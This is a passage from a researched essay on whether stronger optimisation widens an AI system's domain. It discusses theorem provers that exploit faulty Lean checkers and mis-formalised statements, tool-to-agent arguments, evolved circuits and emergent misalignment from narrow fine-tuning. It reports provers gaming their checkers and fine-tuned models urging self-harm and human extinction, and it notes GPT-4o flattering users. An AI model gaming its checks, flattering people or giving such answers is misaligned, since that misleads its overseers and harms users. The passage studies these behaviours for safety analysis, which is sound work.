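The same audit used automated text comparison to estimate how often the formal statements differed in meaning from the original problems. For DeepSeek's miniF2F test proofs, the estimate was 15.2 per cent. The method is rough, but the figure is close to one that experts had produced by hand. *Ground False* found a higher rate in ProofNet, where 104 of 367 formal statements were mathematically false and another 100 differed from the problem they were meant to express.

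Many of these errors come from small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. Lean has to give every calculation a result, so dividing by zero gives zero. If a translator uses natural numbers, which can't be negative, 2 − 3 also gives zero. A translator can also leave out an assumption or include assumptions that contradict each other. If the assumptions contradict each other, a prover can prove any conclusion from them, because no situation satisfies them all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements, some of them copies or revisions of others, and found 398 issues that the computer could confirm, such as counterexamples and contradictory assumptions.

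Provers do exploit such errors. In DeepSeek's revised paper, the model solved a problem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, by using an inconsistency in the problem's assumptions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a more prominent case from the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved Problem 124 because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. People discovered the mistake only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

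Aristotle's proof of the formal statement was valid. Errors in a formal statement can also make it impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements and tested two small provers that had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two.

Models that write the formal statement themselves have even more opportunity to make a problem easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested whether they do this by giving two general models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 logic problems to translate and prove. It found no evidence that they systematically chose convenient translations. This is reassuring about those models on fairly simple problems, but it is weaker evidence about a prover whose training directly rewards it for every proof that passes.

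### How reliable can a checker become?

GasStationManager expects developers to keep finding new faults. A model rewarded for passing the checker will eventually find any weakness if it explores enough, possibly without anyone noticing. One proposed safeguard is to include some false theorems in the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must have a fault. Rute objects that a language model may not try to exploit the fault on a theorem that is obviously false. GasStationManager also worries that developers who discard every model they catch might select for models that avoid the false theorems.

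Another suggestion is to have a second language model read each proof without using Lean. GasStationManager tried this on the faulty miniF2F proof, and both OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 identified the missing step. But both also rejected a correct proof that relied on a complicated chain of tactics. Such a model could flag suspicious proofs for closer inspection, but it could not replace the checker.

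Rute is more optimistic because the part of Lean that people must trust can be very small, and experts can inspect it closely or compare its results with those of independent checkers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the Lean community has since released a stricter tool, comparator, which limits the assumptions and tactics a proof may use. DeepSeek's false proofs partly support Rute's view, since the kernel worked correctly and better use of existing tools would have caught them.

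However, a small kernel helps only if everyone relies on it. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a joke proof that exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code that carried it out. Its researchers came across the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. As in the Kimina proofs, the trick required trusting the compiler, and Lean's report on the proof listed this extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. Some users will still want to trust the compiler because it makes large calculations practical. Each addition to the trusted software creates more places where a search could find a fault.

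During training, then, the checker as people have implemented it and the statements they ask it to check limit a prover's search. The mathematics they had in mind limits the search only as far as they have expressed it in that software. DeepSeek's prover found proofs that the checker accepted but that fell outside the intended mathematics, and it took human readers to notice.

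## Can more capability widen a searcher's domain by itself?

DeepSeek's prover exploited a faulty check, but no one has shown that it modelled anything outside Lean. Some writers think that enough optimisation could give stronger systems broad models or goals that their developers never asked for. If more capability were sufficient by itself, these models or goals would appear when developers added computing power, parameters or training time without changing the inputs, outputs, training data or scoring.

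### Planning as a by-product

Carlsmith's byproducts argument is that if planning with a broad model of the world helps with many tasks, heavily optimised systems may often end up doing it, whether or not their developers want them to. He mentions two other routes. A system might infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it, or several narrow systems might behave like an agent once they are connected.

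Carlsmith describes a deliberate version of the last route, in which a company automates its chief executive. One system predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third judges whether a plan is legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. The combined system plans towards the company's goals, even though none of its parts has to. This would count as a by-product only if nobody had designed it.

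For a single trained system, the argument assumes that broad planning improves performance on the training task, that the inputs contain enough information to build a broad model, and that training can find this solution without first settling on a narrower one that works equally well. Extra capability mainly helps with finding the solution, because a larger network and longer training allow more solutions to be found. It does not add information to the inputs. Internet text plausibly contains enough information for a system trained to predict it to build a broad model, but a chess engine's inputs do not.

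Carlsmith is cautious about predicting which abilities a task requires. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving seems to require. He says classifying proteins and translating languages don't seem to require agentic planning at current levels of performance, though he leaves open whether they would at the limits of optimisation.

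He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who worries that planning may be a default result of optimising anything hard enough. The quotation comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital that defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing an action because of its predicted results. Natural selection doesn't reason this way. It has no model of the future and only preserves what reproduced in the past, so it did not respond at once when people began to use birth control. But it selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do predict and plan.

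Yudkowsky's argument requires the search to cover a "sufficiently general space" of candidates that includes planners, and the planners to do better than the rest. The look-ahead that researchers found in Leela and the Sokoban networks partly supports him, since nobody programmed it in, but that planning covered only the board. Arbital's definition of a consequentialist already includes a chess program that searches far ahead, but only within a narrow domain. Humans can also follow consequences from one domain into another. For example, a chess move can win a game, which wins a tournament, which pays for a hired car to fetch milk from the supermarket.

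Hard optimisation could therefore produce planning without widening the searcher's domain. Natural selection is weak evidence that the domain would widen, because our ancestors sensed and acted in the real world, and their survival depended on food, predators, weather and one another. A broad model was useful to them and they had the information to build one, but neither was true of AlphaZero.

### Tools that search for plans

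The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a related worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", which answers questions or suggests plans but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued for such systems in a 2012 post, quoted in *superintelligence 16 tool ais*, a guide for an online reading group on the book. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest, but the agent carries it out while the tool shows it to the user, as Google Maps does with a route.

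According to *From Superinelligence*, a set of unsigned notes on Bostrom's book, he is concerned that a powerful tool would need strong internal search and planning, which might lead to unintended agent-like behaviour. The developers would then have an agent without the precautions they would have taken had they meant to build one.

This assumes that a powerful tool has to search, which *superintelligence 16 tool ais* questions. For example, a tool could describe the likely consequences of a user's plan, and its developers could score it on accuracy instead of on the effects of its answers. It might only perform a complicated calculation on its input, without comparing candidates, which is fairly close to what AlphaFold does.

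Even among tools that search, behaviour depends heavily on what the search scores. The reading-group guide compares two tools asked to help make paperclips. One searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user followed it. The other searches for a message that would lead to many paperclips once the user had read it. The two searches could be equally powerful, but only the second favours persuasive messages, because the first would score a good plan highly even if it sounded too unpleasant for anyone to follow.

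Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, makes a more specific argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best way to reach some goal with the user's money, energy and influence. The user also has the tool itself, which may be their most powerful resource. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The plan might not mention creating an agent. It could do so as a side effect, or it could ensure that the user keeps consulting the tool and following its advice.

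For this to happen, the tool must judge plans by their effects in the real world, consider plans that involve the tool itself, and have a model that covers what it could do as an agent. One commenter made this last point, saying the tool would need to understand its own workings and how they might change. Somebody must also carry out the plan. In principle the user can refuse, but *Tools versus agents*, another forum post, warns that a tool might return a very long list of plans, most of them terrible, with the good ones missing.

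Another commenter objected that a tool told to "do X and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would keep going. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent, because stopping the current calculation does not limit what the hardware and software do later. He seems right about that, but his reply doesn't support the argument's other premises. He also said he could construct a toy case in which the argument holds, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

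Armstrong's argument does not extend to Stockfish. Stockfish's plans are sequences of chess moves, and Stockfish is not a piece on the board, so more search would never produce a plan that uses Stockfish as an agent. In a tool that already models the world and itself, greater capability could make such a plan more attractive. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about broad tools, but it provides no mechanism by which a narrow tool would become broad.

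### Why training doesn't reward unused knowledge

The opposing argument comes from how training works. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that any neurons a chess program devotes to the real world are wasted, because they don't help it choose chess moves. A little calculus makes this more precise.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its average error on the inputs it receives. With the same penalty on large parameters that AlphaZero uses, the quantity to reduce is:

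L(θ) = average over x in D of ℓ(f(x, θ), y) + c‖θ‖²

Here D is the set of training positions, f(x, θ) is the network's output for position x, y is the target, and ℓ measures the error. We can divide the parameters into two groups. Group α determines the chess moves. Group β represents something outside chess, such as the computer's power supply, and changing the parameters in β never alters the output for any position in D.

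Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter according to how the total would respond to a small change in it. For β, that response is:

∂L/∂β = average over x in D of (∂ℓ/∂f × ∂f/∂β) + 2cβ

Since β never alters the output, ∂f/∂β is zero for every training position, so the average is zero and only the penalty remains. With a step size of η, each update multiplies β by (1 − 2ηc), which is slightly less than one. If η is 0.1 and c is 0.0001, β shrinks to about 14 per cent of its original size after 100,000 updates.

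A component that never affects AlphaZero's moves also can't affect which positions it trains on later, because the moves determine those positions. The component also takes up parameters that could have improved the network's chess. Training therefore does not favor forming such a component, and it slowly erodes any that the network starts with.

The result depends on β having no effect at all within the domain. If knowledge of the outside world improved even a few chess moves, training would strengthen that knowledge. Karvonen's models learned to estimate the skill of human players for this reason.

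### What self-play can teach

Training can't strengthen knowledge that the network has no way to acquire. In AlphaZero's self-play, the games depend on the rules, the training program and a supply of random numbers. Call the games G, the rules and program R, and the state of the outside world W. I(G; W) is the mutual information between the games and the world, meaning how much someone could learn about one by studying the other. If the random numbers are unrelated to the world, then:

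I(G; W) ≤ I(R; W)

AlphaZero's network can learn a great deal about what follows from the rules of chess by playing 44 million games, but neither those games nor another billion can give it more information about the world than the rules and the program already contain. Those contain a little, since someone who studied the rules might guess that their inventors knew about kings and castles.

AlphaZero's training games contain almost no information even about the computer's speed, because each search ran for a fixed number of simulations, however long that took. If each search had run for a fixed time, a faster computer would have chosen somewhat better moves, and the games would have contained a little information about the hardware.

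Games against people are different, because players' moves carry information about them. A commenter under *Chess bots do not have goals* doubts that AlphaGo could learn much about an opponent from moves on a Go board. A network with an estimated 8.2 million parameters, the commenter adds, may also be too small to hold a complex picture of the world. The commenter contrasts AlphaGo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that learned to flatter users into approving of its answers. In chess, however, Karvonen's models could detect a player's skill.

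### What these arguments leave open

Wasted capacity matters less as networks grow. Neumann and Gros's largest Connect Four networks, for example, would have gained almost nothing from more parameters, so a useless component would have displaced very little. If limited capacity were all that kept networks narrow, the largest ones would be the most likely to widen. The information limit does not weaken as networks grow, so it is a better reason to expect AlphaZero to stay narrow at any size.

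Training also leaves a network's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. The average in the formula covers only positions in D, so two networks that give the same outputs there have the same average error, even if they respond quite differently to a board with three white kings. Because that difference doesn't affect the error, the post's claim that training wouldn't extend a wish to win beyond the board has some support, but training doesn't rule out a wish that extends that far either. A network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds, and the gradient argument can't be used to predict which.

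A component can also be useful in the domain and work outside it. Planning is the obvious candidate, since proposing an action, predicting its result and comparing alternatives are much the same in chess and in business. The post's author concedes that training a language model on chess might produce tree-search routines that the model could use for other tasks. The gradient argument doesn't apply to such routines, because they improve the model's chess.

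A planner can only plan about what it models. If a network represents only chess, even very general planning machinery inside it can only plan about chess. If developers later trained that network on other subjects, or connected it to a model of the world, it might become a broad planner with little further work. Its existing capability would have been an important contribution, but the developers would have widened its domain.

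### Few goals or few outputs?

The post's author and the MIRI staff member who replied agree that chess programs are safe, but they disagree about why. The author says the programs have no goal of winning in the real world. The staff member says they are safe because they have a very small set of possible actions, "not because they aren't pursuing goals".

The author also suspected that Yudkowsky and many others believe enough optimisation would make even a chess bot dangerous. The staff member had worked on *The Problem*, the MIRI essay that prompted the post, and had never heard anyone express this belief. MIRI uses chess mainly to show that AI can surpass people at a cognitive task and can work towards one result over many moves. So it is unclear whether anyone defends the claim that capability alone would widen a chess engine's domain.

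Some of their disagreement is about words. The author calls a system goal-oriented only if a simple description of its goal predicts what it does, and "trying to win" does not predict what a chess program does outside the game. The staff member accepts that systems can pursue a goal more or less robustly, and still calls it a goal. Their views only lead to different predictions once a system has more outputs. Neither of them works through such cases, but these predictions seem to follow:

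| Change | If the program has no goal beyond chess moves | If it has a goal but too few outputs to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers connect computer commands to a finished chess engine | It does not use them to win | It uses them to win only if it can predict what they do |
| Developers train an engine with working commands that can affect the result | It learns to use commands that help it win | It learns to use commands that help it win |
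| Developers train a language model to win at chess, then let it run commands | It plays chess and leaves the commands alone | It may use the commands to win |

The first change would tell us little, because an ordinary engine has no model of what the commands do. The second would produce the same behaviour whichever view is right, and it would widen the training environment as well as the outputs. Only the third would distinguish the two views. It requires a system that already understands computers, so no experiment on Stockfish or AlphaZero could show which is right.

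The third case also affects how reassuring narrow outputs are. If the author is right, developers could give a system more outputs without much danger as long as they kept its training narrow. If the staff member is right, every new output would need checking, and there would soon be too many to check.

Theorem provers don't fit the staff member's explanation well, because nobody can list a prover's possible outputs in advance. When the author asked about them, the staff member guessed that the vast majority are safe even under strong optimisation, but admitted to not having looked into the question. If most provers are safe, something other than a short list of outputs must explain it, such as narrow training or the fact that people run their output only to check it.

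### Circuits that used what was in the room

Engineers have also run searches whose candidates were physical circuits. These searches are a useful test for both sides because a circuit responds to its surroundings in ways its designers may not have listed.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz), and the circuit had to reach it without capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by opening and closing electronic switches. An evolutionary algorithm proposed sets of connections, measured the resulting circuits, and combined and altered the best ones. Each circuit received this score:

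score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

In this formula, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements, included so that a steadier signal scores higher. If the frequency was 60 cycles a second or less, the score was just a. Layzell had found that transistors almost never begin to oscillate by chance, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

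Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and those signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, so the search had in effect built a radio input that nobody had given the circuits.

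Other circuits depended on their surroundings in stranger ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reconnected them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order.

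Physical searches had produced unplanned senses before. In 1958, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Iron threads grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask increased the current when the device responded to sound, and in about half a day it had grown threads that could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. He grew other versions that detected magnetism and acidity.

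None of these devices had a model of the world. The evolutionary algorithm received only scores, and ten transistors could hardly represent a laboratory. Bird and Layzell found that the radio's signal was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. *Superintelligence Now!*, a popular article from How We Get To Next, wrongly describes the output as a reliable wave almost indistinguishable from an engineer's, and treats the radio as a warning about machines too clever to contain. The circuit was not clever, and it could not have kept its signal if someone had switched off the computers.

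This result supports the case for widening in one respect, because a search for one thing produced a new connection to the outside world that the experimenters discovered only afterwards. Developers therefore can't assume that a narrow task, or the absence of a world model, will keep a search within the resources they intended it to use. The result is still consistent with a gradient argument, since picking up radio signals improved the score.

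But the experiments don't show that greater capability caused the widening. The search was weak by modern standards, and Bird and Layzell did not compare weaker and stronger versions of it. They attribute the new sensor to the setting, in which physical circuits were made of parts that had no fixed function and responded to many kinds of influence. They consider it practically impossible to evolve a new sensor in simulation, because the programmer must decide in advance which influences to include. Layzell's oscillators did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected the real circuits to have.

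AlphaZero's self-play is a simulation of this kind, in which only the influences its programmers included affect a game. This fits the information argument, although a software fault can add unplanned influences, as the opponents' limited memory did in the tic-tac-toe competition. A program that designed proteins and selected them by testing them in living cells would be more like Layzell's board, because its search could come to depend on anything in the laboratory that affected the measurements, even if it modelled only proteins.

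## Does stronger performance require broader training?

Bird and Layzell's circuits were affected by the real laboratory around them, while AlphaZero trained in a simulation that contained only a board game. Developers who want a narrow system could also train it in a simulation, but many tasks have no simulation as good as AlphaZero's. For those tasks, the most practical way to build a strong system may be to train it on much more than the task.

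### Why developers might train broadly for a narrow job

In his argument from available techniques, Carlsmith suggests that developers may have little training data for most useful tasks. It could then be more efficient to build one system that learns new tasks from a few examples than to automate each task separately. For example, developers might train planners alongside other agents until the planners had a broad picture of how the world works. They could then fine-tune the planners, giving them some further training on a particular task.

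Developers can have reason to build broad systems even if nobody wants breadth for its own sake. Carlsmith compares this to making tables when flammable wood is the only or cheapest material. Manufacturers would have an incentive to make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. He adds that training on internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own situation.

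Carlsmith credits part of this argument to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who contrasts two approaches to building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers design a separate device for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and applies them to others with little or no extra training. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word and then achieved leading results on several other language tasks.

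Ngo expects the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever developers can collect plenty of data, perhaps including much of medicine, law and mathematics. He doubts it will produce a good AI chief executive. A chief executive's decisions depend on the company's industry, culture, rivals and government, which nobody can simulate well, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from directly. He expects developers to build one sooner by training a system on other tasks with plenty of data.

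### When narrow practice is enough

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that the task-based approach can work so well without producing generality because developers can produce skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a program that stores a good action for every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. The program barely generalises, but with enough stored situations it could master any video game.

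A rough calculation shows how many situations such a program needs. Suppose that situations differ in d independent ways, each with a range of length L, and that a stored example is useful up to a distance of about r. The number of examples needed is then roughly:

N ≈ (L ÷ r)^d

If L is ten times r, a task with three kinds of variation needs about 1,000 examples, and a task with ten kinds needs about 10 billion. Doubling r, so that each example is useful twice as far away, would reduce the number needed for the second task from 10 billion to about 10 million. A system that generalises better therefore has a much bigger advantage on complicated tasks, unless examples are extremely easy to get.

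AlphaZero played about 1,360 training games of chess a second, and the rules gave each one an exact score. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people may disagree about which decision was responsible. Narrow training should therefore work best when developers can simulate a task quickly, score each attempt exactly and run as many attempts as they want.

These conditions are only a guide. AlphaFold had no simulator, but decades of laboratory work had produced enough data to replace one. AlphaZero's network had to generalise within chess rather than look up stored positions, because its 44 million training games cover a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

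Gaps in what a system has practised can still matter. Chollet describes OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. KataGo's losses to adversaries followed a similar pattern.

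Some of Chollet's evidence is now dated. He noted in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games, but AlphaProof later applied AlphaZero's learning method to mathematics. He also believed that neural networks of the time could generalise only to situations close to their training data, and he proposed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test for broader generalisation. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's general model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of ARC. His claim that we can learn little about a chess program's generality from its skill does not depend on either point.

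### Why provers needed a head start

Theorem proving seems to meet all three conditions. Lean takes little compute to run and scores each proof exactly, and a prover can practise for as long as its developers fund it. Yet AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both started from broadly trained language models.

An untrained system can get useful feedback from chess because even random moves sometimes lead to checkmate. In Lean, its random text would almost never prove anything, and it can't learn from a checker that rejects every attempt. A language model has already learned roughly what proofs look like, so some of its attempts succeed. Broad training also helped supply AlphaProof's problems, since DeepMind used Gemini to translate them into Lean.

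A fourth condition, therefore, is that a beginner must succeed often enough to improve. Broad training is one way to meet it, but there are others. AlphaGeometry 2's language model, for example, learned from synthetic data alone. Self-play also helps beginners, because a weak player faces an equally weak opponent.

### A task that networks learned only with broader data

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this condition directly with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network receives a string with two parts, control digits and task digits. The control digits specify which subtasks to do. The answer depends on certain task digits, but the network is not told which ones.

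In a small invented version with four task digits, 1 0 1 1, subtask A uses the first and third digits, which contain two 1s, so the answer is even. Subtask B uses the second and fourth, which contain one, so the answer is odd. If the control digits switch on both subtasks, the network must give the parity of all four digits. There are three 1s, so the answer is odd. The network could count them directly, or solve A and B separately and combine the answers, since an even number plus an odd one is odd.

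The real experiment had 64 task digits and four subtasks, each using a different set of four digits. The composite task switched on all four subtasks, so it depended on 16 digits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding most of the digits doesn't help, because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 will still be right only half the time, since the missing digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

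Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on the composite task alone, from different random starting points. None had learned it after 2 billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the composite task and the four simple subtasks, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. Most of those 27 needed no more than 200 million.

The subtasks probably helped because the networks learned them first and then combined the answers. Comparing networks of different depths supports this. The networks that succeeded 27 times had two hidden layers, so one layer could solve the subtasks and the next could combine them. Networks with a single hidden layer of the same width learned more slowly and succeeded 19 times out of 40. When Michaud and colleagues widened that layer until the network had about as many parameters as the deeper one, it succeeded only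 16 times. But the single-layer networks also benefited from the simple subtasks, so combining answers from an earlier layer can't explain the whole effect.

This is clear evidence that a network can fail to learn a narrow task from examples of that task alone, but learn it when the training is broader. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and say they don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a large collection of text.

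The broader training data also covered a narrow range, since all five tasks used the same digits and the four extra ones were components of the fifth. A comparable chess program would practise simple endgames before full games, which would not teach it anything about people or computers. The experiment therefore supports training on the parts of a task, but it does not show that a strong system needs a model of the wider world.

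### Specialists and general models in three domains

Michaud and colleagues begin their paper by saying that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general. This fairly describes recent AI systems in mathematics, but not those in chess or protein structure.

| Domain | Source of practice | Score | Feedback for a beginner | Strongest systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Unlimited self-play | Exact | Frequent | Specialist engines |
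| Protein structure | An archive of experiments | Distance from the measured structure | On every prediction | Specialist predictors |
| Mathematics | Unlimited attempts, but a limited supply of good problems | Exact for formal proofs, if the statement is right | Rare without a head start | General models, often with extra training in mathematics |

The strongest chess engines are all specialists, and nobody has reported a general model that plays as well as Stockfish when choosing its own moves. A general model that can run programs could use Stockfish to choose its moves, but the skill would still come from the specialist.

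Specialist systems also lead in protein structure prediction. They include AlphaFold 3 and, according to its developer Isomorphic Labs, IsoDDE. After DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on a wider range of molecules, it outperformed tools designed only to place ligands. The broader data may have helped, but DeepMind changed the method at the same time, and all the data still described molecular structures.

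Mathematics has moved the other way, toward general models. In 2024, the best-known results came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. By April 2025, the general model DeepSeek-V3 was doing about as well on high-school competition problems as the specialist prover built from it, although DeepSeek-V3 only had to find the answers, while the prover had to write formal proofs.

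General models then improved very quickly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, was about 5 per cent when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. FrontierMath problems require answers rather than Lean proofs, so these scores don't show how a specialist prover would compare. But Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that general models can now do formal mathematics too.

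Breadth may not have caused this improvement. Developers of general models have far more money and computing power than most groups that build specialist provers, and they also give their models a lot of narrow practice. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studied several models that write out their reasoning before they answer, all trained partly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check.

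The fairest comparison would train one model on general text and another only on mathematical writing, giving both the same computing power and the same practice in mathematics. If the mathematics-only model did as well, the lead of general models would be due to resources and practice. The result would still be hard to interpret because mathematical writing contains much ordinary language.

The pattern supports Carlsmith's argument in tasks like theorem proving, where beginners rarely succeed and good problems are scarce. It does not show that the best performance always requires broad training, because chess engines passed the best humans without it and have kept improving in the two decades since.

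### Cutting a broad network down

Even if developers have to train a model broadly to reach a high level of skill, they might be able to remove the parts they don't need afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, but Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share neurons.

In one experiment, researchers trained parity networks on two unrelated groups of subtasks, then tried to remove one group's composite task while keeping the other's. They deleted neurons starting with those that contributed least to the task they wanted to keep. Performance on that task usually fell quickly, though a short period of extra training could restore it. The same training often restored some of the unwanted skill too, even though it included no examples of that skill. The two skills were much more entangled from some random starting points than from others.

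It worked better to train the network further on the wanted task before deleting anything, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. The researchers could then delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill did not return however many neurons they kept.

They also tried this kind of deletion, called pruning, on more realistic tasks. One was to recognise only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers. They pruned a larger network that recognised all ten digits. This produced smaller networks with less training data than training a small network from scratch or training it to imitate the large one (distillation). Only pruning could consistently reach 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

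They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, to predict text in Python files. For a given final size and amount of new data, pruning again worked better than distillation or training from scratch. The comparison doesn't count Llama's original training, so it applies only to developers who already have a general model. Carlsmith expects developers in that situation to start from the general model.

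The Llama result is much weaker evidence that developers can make a general model narrow. Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, once the model had some extra training. So the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the models may have kept much of their other knowledge.

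Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for strong narrow systems depend on what general models have learned. If a model's abilities come from many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. If they come from one general method of thinking, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be much harder to make.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

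Developers more often specialise a general model by fine-tuning it. This can substantially change the model's behaviour outside the chosen task, as Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers whose code contained security flaws.

The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

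Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it well beyond programming. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, while good advice in the same fields did not. Bad advice had a similar effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain the effect.

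The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer it writes. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned on other questions as training continued. Because a score carries much less information than a complete example, this result suggests that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour and that training only needed to strengthen it.

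To look for that representation, the researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found a feature, which they named "toxic persona", that was most active on text associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

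This fits the gradient argument well. Training does not favour a component that never affects the task, but a feature that represents bad characters helps a model write bad advice. Because the model uses the same feature in other subjects, strengthening it for one task changes its behaviour elsewhere. AlphaZero has no such feature to strengthen, because nothing in its games requires it to represent bad characters.

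Fine-tuning can apparently produce the broad change more easily than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues had earlier found a generally misaligned solution to be more efficient and stable than one confined to the training subject. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate in different ways while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. No version learned the financial task equally well while giving substantially less misaligned answers to other questions. They tested only one model and one dataset in this experiment, and a different method might still succeed.

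Domingues and colleagues show how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved badly in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training the models on good answers to the same questions produced shifts close to zero.

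The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its average shift. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable models are more prone to this kind of spread, since size is only a rough guide to capability. Some of the shift in Ministral may reflect lost ability, because its scores on ordinary tests fell by nearly seven percentage points. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left part of the network unchanged. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

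On the eight questions that most studies use, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, but the broader test showed that they had become more discriminatory. So the original result with GPT-4o does not hold unchanged for every model, and a short test can miss changes in a model's behavior.

These results don't mean that specialising a general model has to make it dangerous. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Developers who fine-tune on accurate data should expect far fewer problems than those who train on deliberately bad advice. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on an ordinary set of general instructions made three models substantially more likely to give harmful answers.

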